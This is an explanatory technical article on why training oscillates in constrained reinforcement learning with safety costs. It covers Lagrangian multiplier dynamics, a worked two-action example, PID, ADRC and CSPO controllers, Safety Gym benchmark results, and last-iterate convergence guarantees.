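# Training stability of reinforcement learning with learned safety cost functions

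## Safety costs, constraints and what stable training means

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. A delivery robot might earn reward for each parcel and incur cost for each collision. In most research, the programmers of a simulator write the cost by hand, and it never changes. Outside simulators, often nobody can write it by hand, so a learned model has to supply it, and that model sometimes keeps learning while the agent does. Training may then settle, swing back and forth around the limit, or fail, depending largely on how the cost and the agent's behaviour affect each other.

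### The training loop

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (the positions and speeds of everything in the simulation, say) and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r(s,a)$. The rule for picking actions is the policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern work it is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the total reward it can expect over an episode:

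$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward received now.

Policy gradient methods estimate how the return would change if each weight moved slightly, then move the weights in the direction that raises it. The estimate rests on a comparison: did this action turn out better or worse than one should have expected from that state? In symbols,

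$$\nabla_\theta J_r \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big)\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity once the agent has committed to action $a$. A second network, the critic, learns to predict these values.

The superscript $\pi$ indicates that both quantities describe the future under one particular policy, so their correct values change when the policy changes. The data change too, because an agent that acts differently visits different states. Ordinary reinforcement learning has this circularity even without a safety cost.

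### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It takes the problem above and adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

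The quantity $J_c(\pi)$ is the cost return, and a human picks $d$. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Note that the constraint binds an average: a policy may have some dreadful episodes so long as enough mild ones make up for them. (Stricter versions exist, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode or a separate limit in every state.)

The cost limit $d$ and the cost return must be on the same scale, as Lim and Yoo (2026) point out in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. Many tasks set $d$ as an undiscounted sum. For example, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, incurring that cost at every step gives a discounted cost return of only about 2.5, so using 25 as the limit on the discounted return makes the constraint about ten times looser.

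Subtracting the cost from the reward requires choosing a penalty, and in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the right one from the desired level of safety before running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. They give the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that safety usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost bring no useful benefit. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit can express this.

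Most safe reinforcement learning uses primal-dual methods to adjust the fine, according to Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*. A primal-dual method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

in which the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. It updates the policy to raise this objective and, in turn or at the same time, raises $\lambda$ while the cost return exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy complies.

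Even when the cost is separate from the reward, someone still has to specify it. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost, since a badly written cost function also produces unsafe agents. They reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also suspect that learned costs would transfer better between tasks, because a cost for striking a human applies to any job, while a reward for assembling widgets is not much help with other products. This was a conjecture, as every cost in their own experiments came directly from the simulator.

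### Where a safety signal enters

"Safety cost" can mean a per-step cost, a prediction of future cost, or a safety reading that the policy takes as input. These three behave differently when the policy changes.

The constraint applies to the sum of the per-step costs $c(s,a)$. Usually $c$ is a fixed function of state and action. For example, entering a hazard might always incur a cost of 1, whichever policy the robot follows. The cost return still changes with the policy, because different policies visit different states. When $c$ is a model that is retrained during the run, the cost function itself also changes.

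Predicted future cost changes with the policy even when the cost function $c$ is fixed. Suppose a robot is in a state with cost 0, one step from a hazard that costs 1 to enter. The expected cost of its next move is 0.5 under a reckless policy that enters the hazard with probability 0.5, but only 0.01 under a careful policy that enters with probability 0.01. The network that learns to predict future cost is called the cost critic. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, which replaces reward with cost in the value functions $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$.

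Giving the policy a safety signal as an extra input changes what it can react to but not its objective. For instance, the robots in OpenAI's simulator receive separate lidar-style readings for each kind of object, so their observations include how near the hazards are. These readings depend only on the state. If the extra input is instead the output of a cost critic, its value for the same state changes after every critic update, and the policy has to adapt to the new values.

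The per-step cost can itself be known, frozen or co-trained, and much of the question of stability turns on which. A known cost is a formula that someone wrote down. A frozen cost is a model that engineers train beforehand and then hold fixed while the policy trains. It may be wrong, and the policy may well find the places where it is wrong, but the optimiser still faces one unchanging CMDP. A co-trained cost keeps updating during policy training, on data that the policy helps to produce. If $\hat c_k$ is the model after $k$ updates, the constraint at that moment is $J_{\hat c_k}(\pi)\le d$. A policy can go from acceptable to unacceptable without changing at all. (The cost critic needs continual updating under any of these, since it follows the policy.)

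Published comparisons can blur these distinctions. The Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) algorithm, introduced in 2017, enforces the limit at each update. The original experiments shaped the cost with a learned predictor of failure. Ray and colleagues dropped that predictor in their benchmark and found that CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, contrary to the earlier result. They attributed this to approximation errors and harder tasks, which seems plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of removing the predictor.

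### The simulated tasks

Much of the field's evidence comes from Safety Gym, a benchmark built by Ray and colleagues, or from its successor. A robot moves through a cluttered arena in a physics simulator. The robot is Point (which turns and drives on a plane), Car (which has two driven wheels) or Doggo (which has four legs), and its job is to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. It incurs a cost of 1 on any step where it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode so the agent can't memorise a route. The benchmark has 18 tasks with constraints, and the original experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds per task.

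Those experiments show how much reward an agent can lose by obeying the limit. Ray and colleagues scored each algorithm relative to unconstrained PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut the excess over the limit to 0.026 of the unconstrained figure and kept 0.24 of the return. On the Doggo tasks, its return rounded to zero at the reported precision.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after the software it depended on lost support. They added robots, camera-based and multi-agent tasks, and a family of velocity tasks in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving and incurs cost for moving too fast. On the velocity tasks, PPO with a multiplier cut cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent. Averaged over those tasks, every safe algorithm stayed within the cost limit, although one reached 2.38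 times the limit on the humanoid. On navigation tasks, Ji and colleagues saw pronounced oscillation, which they connect with the randomness of the layouts. Sparse feedback probably contributes too. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that in the goal and push tasks a cost appears only when the robot touches a hazard, and lists this among the reasons real training curves depart from theory. Velocity tasks are therefore an easier test of stability than navigation tasks.

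The suite is still in regular use. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares stabilising methods on Safety-Gymnasium, and Lim and Yoo have ported some of the Safety Gym tasks to run on accelerator chips. The simulator computes the true cost in all of these tasks, so a researcher studying learned costs can hide the true cost from the agent and use it for scoring.

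### Measuring stability

Training stability is how steadily reward and cost settle during training. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes variation over time within a training run, variation between runs, and variation between repeated trials of one finished policy.

Within a run, the main concern is oscillation of the cost return around the limit, which averages can hide. For example, a run whose 1,000-step episodes alternate between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 has the same cost rate, 0.025 per step, as a run whose episodes all have a cost of 25. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate as a measure of safety during training but acknowledge that it misses this oscillation. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses two measures that detect it, the spread of performance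 inside a sliding window and the average size of the worst drops. The paper applies them to reward, but they could also be applied to cost. Even the raw curve needs careful reading because, as Lim and Yoo point out, when the policy updates mid-episode, the episode's total includes costs from actions that earlier policies took.

Violations during training can be counted directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often cost exceeded the limit during training, by how much, and the average cost. In a box-pushing task with TRPO (a policy gradient method that restricts the size of each step), the ordinary multiplier update gave a violation rate of 54.86 percent and an average cost of 30.97. The paper's update rule reduced these to 29.11 percent and 20.48. The gain was smaller with a different base algorithm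 on a race-car task, where the violation rate fell from 71.44 to 68.41 percent.

The last iterate, the policy that training ends with, needs separate attention because many convergence guarantees concern a random mixture of all the policies produced during training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that such a guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, while the final policy may oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that a policy drawn from the mixture may badly exceed the limit. In the run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50, the mixture's average cost exactly meets a limit of 25, but half of its policies cost double the limit.

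Mean cost alone is not enough to judge a final policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) distinguishes violations (episodes with cost above the limit) from catastrophes (episodes with cost above four times the limit). On a simulated driving task, PPO with a multiplier produced violations in 20.8 percent of test episodes and catastrophes in 13.2 percent, so nearly two-thirds of the violations were catastrophes.

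The same experiment shows why the spread across seeds matters. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and changing it should ideally change little. Adding a vision-language safety signal improved the catastrophe rate in four of the six seed-matched comparisons and worsened it in the other two, which is very weak evidence that the signal helps. Liu and colleagues report a more extreme spread for SAC-Lag, an off-policy algorithm (one that reuses old data) with a multiplier. Its final cost was 195.3 ± 389.3 on a running task with a limit of 25, from 100 test episodes for each of five seeds. Those figures are almost exactly what one would get if four seeds had no cost and the fifth had a cost of about 976 in every 1,000-step episode. If so, the mean doesn't describe any of the runs, since four stayed within the limit and one failed completely.

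These measures are all harder to interpret when the cost model is trained alongside the policy. A fall in the learned cost may mean that the policy has become safer or that the model's scoring has changed. Distinguishing the two requires a fixed reference, such as the simulator's true cost or a held-out set of human labels.

Stability has a different meaning in control engineering, where a physical system is stable if it stays near its resting point, or returns to it, after a disturbance. Ray and colleagues list this property among the definitions of safety that other researchers have used. It describes the robot under a given policy, whereas training stability describes the sequence of policies. Neither kind of stability guarantees the other. For example, a smooth training run can converge on a policy that tips a drone over. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless apply control theory to training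 by treating it as a feedback loop, with the cost return as the quantity under control and the multiplier as the control input. Overshoot and lag then become properties of the training run.

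## Why the penalty weight oscillates even when the cost is known

Zhang and colleagues treat training as a feedback loop. In such a loop, the cost can oscillate around its limit even when the cost function is a fixed formula, because the policy responds to the multiplier and the multiplier responds to the policy's cost, each after a delay. Two equations are enough to produce this oscillation, without a neural network or noise.

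### The Lagrangian and its two updates

A primal-dual method uses the combined objective $\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of cost above the limit $d$. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy exceeds the limit, the adversary can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy complies, $\lambda=0$ minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, which then equals $J_r$. The policy that does best against the adversary therefore solves the original problem.

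Working out the adversary's reply to every candidate policy would be hopeless, so primal-dual methods move both quantities a little at a time. The policy weights $\theta$ go uphill on $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier goes downhill:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\big(\nabla J_r-\lambda_k\nabla J_c\big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ in $\lambda$ is minus the excess cost, which is why going downhill means adding the excess.

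PPO-Lagrangian combines these updates with PPO, which limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Once an action's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction, usually 20 percent, PPO ignores any further gain. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the agent acts for 20,000 steps per round and the algorithm then makes 40 update passes over the data. The multiplier starts at 0.001, so the agent begins almost unconstrained. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, results are sensitive to this starting value and to the multiplier's learning rate. If either is large, reward may suffer, and if they are small, the agent may break the constraint.

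### A two-action example

Take a single state with two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. If $p$ is the probability of the risky action, then expected reward and expected cost both equal $p$, and the best permitted policy is plainly $p=0.3$. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda)=p-\lambda(p-0.3)$$

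Its slope in $p$ is $1-\lambda$ and its slope in $\lambda$ is $-(p-0.3)$. Both vanish at $p=0.3$, $\lambda=1$, the saddle point.

No fixed $\lambda$ leads there. With $\lambda=0.99$ the best response is $p=1$, with $\lambda=1.01$ it is $p=0$, and at exactly 1 every $p$ is equally good. Only a moving multiplier can single out 0.3, and the trouble is how it moves. Write $x=p-0.3$ and $y=\lambda-1$ for the distances from the saddle. For very small steps, the two updates become

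$$\dot x=-y,\qquad \dot y=x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(x^2+y^2\big)=-2xy+2xy=0$$

The distance from the saddle never changes. The pair $(p,\lambda)$ travels around it in a circle.

Finite steps make this worse. If both variables take a simultaneous step of size $\eta$, then

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(x_k-\eta y_k)^2+(y_k+\eta x_k)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_k^2+y_k^2)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, an increase of half a percent. A full lap takes about 63 steps, so the distance grows by 37 percent per lap.

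Training starts at $p=0.5$ with $\lambda$ already at its correct value of 1. The cost is too high, so $\lambda$ rises and $p$ falls. After 16 steps $p$ is back at about 0.3, but $\lambda$ has reached 1.22 and won't come back down until the cost has been below the limit for a while. So $p$ keeps falling, to about 0.07 halfway through the cycle, then rises to 0.57 by the end. During the next cycle it reaches zero. Because a probability can't go lower, the oscillation stops growing, and $p$ then moves between 0 and about 0.65 indefinitely. Over each of these cycles $\lambda$ returns to where it began, so the amounts by which the cost is above and below the limit must cancel, and $p$ averages 0.3. A mixture of all these policies would satisfy the constraint exactly, but the last iterate could be anywhere in the cycle. Researchers try to close this gap with last-iterate proofs.

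Small changes to the algorithm don't make it converge. If the multiplier update uses the new $p$, the pair follows a closed ellipse instead of spiraling outward. If $p$ is a sigmoid function of an adjustable weight, as it would be in a neural network, the orbits in the small-step limit become lopsided but remain closed.

A non-convex Lagrangian can't be the whole cause of the instability, because the Lagrangian in this example is linear in each variable and the updates still circle. Non-convexity may well make the instability worse, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* identifies it as the source of instability in primal-dual methods.

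### Adding a proportional term

The multiplier in the example responds to the accumulated history of excess cost. Suppose the penalty also responds to the excess at this moment. Let $\mu$ be the accumulated part and set

$$\lambda=\mu+K(p-0.3)$$

Now $\dot x=-y-Kx$, with $y=\mu-1$, and differentiating once more gives

$$\ddot x+K\dot x+x=0$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction $K$. The squared distance now shrinks at the rate $2Kx^2$ whenever $p$ is away from 0.3. With simultaneous updates, each step now multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1-\eta K+\eta^2}$ if $K$ is below 2. Above that, the motion no longer oscillates. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=1$, the factor is $\sqrt{0.91}$, about 0.954, and less than 4 percent of the original distance remains after one lap. At $K=0.1$, friction just cancels the outward drift.

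Dropping the accumulated part would leave a permanent violation, because $p$ stops moving only when $\lambda=1$, and a purely proportional penalty reaches 1 only if some excess remains. With $K=10$, the system would settle at $p=0.4$.

### The control view

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They treated the cost return as a quantity to hold at a set point and the multiplier as the control input. The usual multiplier update is an integral controller because it responds to the running sum of past errors. Integral control tends to produce oscillations in which the control trails the error by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in a run where a simulated four-legged robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. The same lag appears in the two-action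 example, where $\lambda$ peaks just as $p$ returns to 0.3.

Their derivation starts from work that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988. For minimising $f(\theta)$ subject to $g(\theta)=0$, with a multiplier learning rate $\alpha$, the two gradient updates combine into

$$\ddot\theta+A\,\dot\theta+\alpha\,g\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

The matrix $A$ acts as friction and depends only on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the two-action example, $f=-p$ and $g=p-0.3$ are both linear, so $A=0$. The oscillations die out on their own if $A$ is positive definite, but the curvature can amplify them if $A$ has negative eigenvalues. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the friction to $A+\beta\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$, and the added matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

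The full rule, proportional-integral-derivative or PID control, is

$$\lambda_k=\Big(K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)_+\Big)_+,\qquad \Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d,\quad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ recovers the ordinary update. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit. In the two-action example an unclipped derivative term acts like extra mass on the spring. It slows the approach to the limit but makes the existing friction less effective, which fits the warning from Stooke and colleagues that derivative control can be prone to instability.

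A faster integral controller also reduces the swings, up to a point. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero in the example and its learning rate is $\alpha$ times the policy's. If we ignore the bounds on $p$, the overshoot and period are both proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Stooke and colleagues saw both shrink as they raised $K_I$ on a navigation task with the four-legged robot, but the return fell too. In 500 policy updates on the button task, noisy cost estimates made the fast controller repeatedly move the penalty between extremes, so the agent had little time to learn the task under a steady penalty. Adding $K_P=0.25$ or $K_P=1$ to a slower integral term removed most of the visible oscillation and kept returns high.

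They repeated the comparison on four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs at each setting. The proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training for all but the largest values of $K_I$. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

A separate source of trouble is the scale of the reward. If the risky action in the example earned 10 instead of 1, the saddle would sit at $\lambda=10$, and every controller setting would need to be ten times larger to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths,

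$$\beta_k=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r(\pi_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c(\pi_k)\rVert}$$

On a simple navigation task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, training runs differed greatly without this correction but were nearly identical when it was applied. The whole objective was also divided by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier changes the direction of the policy update without making the step very large.

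### Later tests of PID control

The 2020 results made PID control look like a cheap and general repair. Later comparisons are much less favourable.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes adding the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, also compares PID with the plain update, both on top of TRPO. The two performed about the same, even after considerable tuning of the PID gains. On a task where a car drives to goals, both had a mean task score of 2.91. PID had the lower mean cost, 13.72 against 16.65, but its worst one percent of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for the plain update. Neither version converged on a task with a reaching arm. These results show that a better controller needn't produce visibly better safety, but the costs are pooled from training, so they don't measure oscillation directly.

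Spoor and colleagues held the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed at each of about twenty-five values per task and trained for 10 million steps, on four navigation tasks with the simplest robot and ten seeds. The best value differed between tasks, and the return fell once $\lambda$ exceeded it. When they varied the cost limit, return and cost were almost linearly related. The two-action example suggests that this matters because, when reward and cost trade off along a straight line, a tiny change in a fixed penalty can move the best policy from one extreme to the other, and there is little curvature to damp the oscillations.

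Surprisingly, the plain automatic update matched the best fixed $\lambda$ on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the near-zero starting multiplier, which lets the agent learn to earn reward before it comes back within the limit, whereas a fixed penalty makes it cautious from the start. Overshooting the limit early may therefore have some value, at least in a simulator where collisions harm nobody.

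They then compared the plain update with proportional-integral control, without a derivative term, on six seeds. The multiplier became smoother on every task. Violations did not follow suit:

| Task | Time over the limit, plain update | Time over the limit, PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

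The percentages count time steps after a run first met the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem into the choice of gains. This seems right, but their test was harsh because it used only one setting, $K_P=K_I=10^{-4}$, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used a $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1. With $K_P=10^{-4}$, an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to the penalty, so the test included almost no proportional control. The integral term also grew slowly, since a constant excess of 25 over 500 policy updates would raise it to just 1.25. This may explain the failure on the goal task. The controller's slow response probably also accounts for some of the smoothness in $\lambda$.

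Experiments in 2026 that used PID as a baseline suggest the same. Zhang and colleagues, who used PID gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, found that PID with PPO had a higher violation rate than the plain update on two of eight tasks with wheeled robots. On a task where a race car pushes a box, for instance, the rate was 70.8 percent with PID and 57.9 percent with the plain update. On the other six tasks, PID's rate was equal or lower by at most nine percentage points, and the standard deviations across seeds were mostly larger than the improvement.

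In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) found that PID gave at least as much return as PPO-Lagrangian on all five velocity tasks. On the simulated cheetah, PID's return was 2,798 against 1,841, with both methods within the cost limit. But PID learned very little on the four navigation tasks. On the goal task with the simplest robot, its return was 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian's plain update. An overly strong penalty early in training would produce this pattern, but the published scores alone can't establish that this was the cause.

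The robot affects how all Lagrangian methods behave, whichever controller they use, so a stability result from one robot is weak evidence about another. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that compares families of safe algorithms across many robot bodies, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. With robot arms, however, they struggled to learn the task, while hierarchical methods (which add a second stage that corrects unsafe actions) did well on both reward and safety. With a four-legged ant, the hierarchical methods had trouble finding a safe policy. Methods based on Constrained Policy Optimization kept their reward high but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints. In Zhang and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian with one set of hyperparameters broke the limit in 0.41 percent of episodes when the ant navigated to goals and in 97.4 percent when the race car pressed buttons. The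 ant's average cost was below 5, so the constraint seldom affected its training.

### A moving target for the cost

The January 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from industrial control. It models the cost return as an object accelerated by the multiplier and an unknown disturbance. The disturbance covers everything else that moves the cost, such as the pull of the reward, sampling noise and the changing policy. A small calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from how the cost has been moving, and the method then adjusts the multiplier to cancel it.

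The controller also stops aiming directly at the limit. It follows a target $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and glides down to $d$:

$$\ddot r=-2c_r\dot r-c_r^2(r-d)$$

The constant $c_r$ sets how fast the target falls toward the limit. Suppose the cost starts level at 60, the limit is 25 and $c_r=0.1$. The target is then about 39 after 20 updates and 26 after 50. This gradual decrease tolerates some violation early on but avoids the large accumulated penalty that causes the later overshoot.

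Once the observer's equation is substituted into the control law, the disturbance estimate drops out. What remains, apart from a small correction for the target's own acceleration, is PID control applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, with gains

$$K_P=k_{ap}+\omega_o k_{ad},\qquad K_I=\omega_o k_{ap},\qquad K_D=k_{ad}+\omega_o$$

Here the user chooses $k_{ap}$ and $k_{ad}$, and $\omega_o$ is the observer's speed, which the algorithm resets during training based on recent changes in cost. In practice, ADRC is PID with a target that moves gradually and gains that adjust automatically. Zhang and colleagues prove that its cost settles at the limit if $\omega_o$ is large enough, but the proof applies to the simplified model of the cost, assumes bounds on how the disturbance behaves, and doesn't cover the neural network policy.

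The abstract gives reductions of up to 74 percent in violations, 89 percent in their size and 67 percent in average cost. Those figures match one comparison in the paper: PPO on the race-car goal task, with PID as the baseline and the best of three values of $k_{ap}$. The violation rate there fell from 79.25 to 20.43 percent. An appendix table lists the same ADRC results under TRPO on the box-pushing task with the ordinary car, where the PID baseline was 38.40 percent and the reduction would be only 47 percent. (The appendix also puts some of the main text's box-pushing results under the goal task, so at least some of the labels are wrong.)

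The mean over five seeds at the default gains is a fairer summary. On the race-car goal task with PPO, the violation rate was 80.9 percent for the plain update, 72.3 for PID and 47.1 for ADRC, with standard deviations between 19 and 25 points. ADRC had the lowest rate on all eight wheeled-robot tasks under PPO, which is stronger evidence than the difference on any one task. Both of its components appear to contribute. Removing either one on the race-car goal task raised the rate from 33.1 percent to 54.1 or 65.4, though the main text and appendix differ on which removal produced which rate. On the button task with the ordinary car, the complete method still broke the limit in 93.7 percent of episodes.

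The violation rate is also an awkward measure of stability because it counts episodes above the limit, while the constraint applies to the average cost. If the limit is 25, a steady policy with a mean cost of 25 and an even scatter around it would break the limit in half of its episodes. A controller can therefore improve its violation rate just by keeping the cost well below the limit. This happened on a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit. With TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39.3 to 0.9 percent, but the average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the reward was a quarter lower than with PID. The run was safer partly because it used only about half of the permitted cost.

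### Scaling the correction by the slope of the constraint

ADRC corrects the timing of the multiplier but does not account for the shape of the constraint. A small change in the policy's weights can alter the cost a great deal near some policies and hardly at all near others. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses this sensitivity to set the strength of the correction.

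Let $g(\theta)=J_c(\pi_\theta)-d$ be the excess cost. To a first approximation, a step $\Delta\theta$ changes it by $\nabla g^{\top}\Delta\theta$. The shortest step that brings the excess to zero is

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g$$

which is short where the constraint is steep and long where it is flat. CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of this step by adding a penalty to the objective. The effect is to replace the multiplier in the policy update with

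$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,(g)_+}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second term is proportional control again, with a gain that depends on the slope, and it switches off when the policy complies. In the two-action example $\nabla g=1$, so the friction acts only on the half of each lap where $p$ exceeds 0.3. That can still be enough. With $\alpha=0.3$ and steps of 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 1 percent per step on that half and grows by about 0.5 percent per step on the other.

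The scaling works best when the slope of the cost is a good guide to the distance from the limit. Suppose the cost $p$ is a sigmoid function of a single weight, so its slope is $p(1-p)$. From $p=0.5$, one full corrective step brings $p$ to 0.31, almost exactly the limit. From $p=0.95$, the slope is so shallow that the same formula overshoots the limit and brings $p$ to nearly zero. Belouadah and colleagues use a fraction of the step and clip and smooth the scaling factor, which should restrain such jumps.

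Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks with five seeds each. On all four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of any method that stayed within the cost limit. Its margin over PPO-Lagrangian was modest on the goal task with the simplest robot (23.8 against 21.8). With the car, PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return, 27.7 against 27.1, but its cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit of 25. CSPO did less well on the cheetah, where its return was 2,008 against PID's 2,798 and its cost was only 15.5, well below the limit of 25. It also needed a different $\alpha$ for each family of tasks, 0.85 for velocity and 0.3 for navigation, although they propose a version that sets $\alpha$ from the size of the current violation.

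Belouadah and colleagues measured recovery by counting the training rounds between the start of a violation and the return to compliance. On the simulated humanoid, recovery took 2.3 rounds where the constraint was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, in line with the method's intended caution where the constraint is steep. CSPO's weak point is that it divides by the squared length of a cost gradient estimated from samples, which they acknowledge is noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous. With a learned cost, errors in the cost model would also affect the gradient.

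## What convergence proofs guarantee for a fixed cost

A primal-dual method can have a convergence proof even if its policy oscillates forever, because the classical proofs apply to the average over a training run. In the two-action example, that average is exactly right although the policy never settles. Newer proofs apply to the last iterate, but they require changes to the algorithm and usually far more computation.

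### Why the classical guarantee covers a mixture

The constraint half of the classical argument is short. Because the multiplier update replaces negative results with zero, $\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(J_c(\pi_k)-d)$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds from $\lambda_0=0$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta_\lambda T}$$

If $\lambda$ stays below some ceiling, the average excess cost, which is also the excess cost of a random mixture of all $T$ policies, shrinks as training gets longer. For the reward, *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) cites a standard result from game theory that the averages of the policy and the multiplier converge to a saddle point if each does about as well over the run as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

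Nothing in the sum limits a single term, which is why one policy drawn from the mixture can still break the limit badly.

Deploying the mixture would mean storing every policy from the run. Averaging the network weights can't replace this, because a network with averaged weights doesn't behave like the average of the networks. On a two-state problem, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average converged when a table stored the policy, but averaging the weights of a neural network did not work. Engineers therefore usually deploy the final policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

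Published curves that average over seeds can hide this gap. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker under a limit on its height, the average looked stable, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

### Adding curvature

In the two-action example, the best response to the multiplier jumps from always risky at $\lambda=0.99$ to always safe at $\lambda=1.01$. Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best response becomes

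$$p^*(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}$$

which is unique for every $\lambda$. With $\tau=0.01$ it is 0.73 at $\lambda=0.99$ and 0.27 at $\lambda=1.01$, and it passes through the desired 0.3 at about 1.008.

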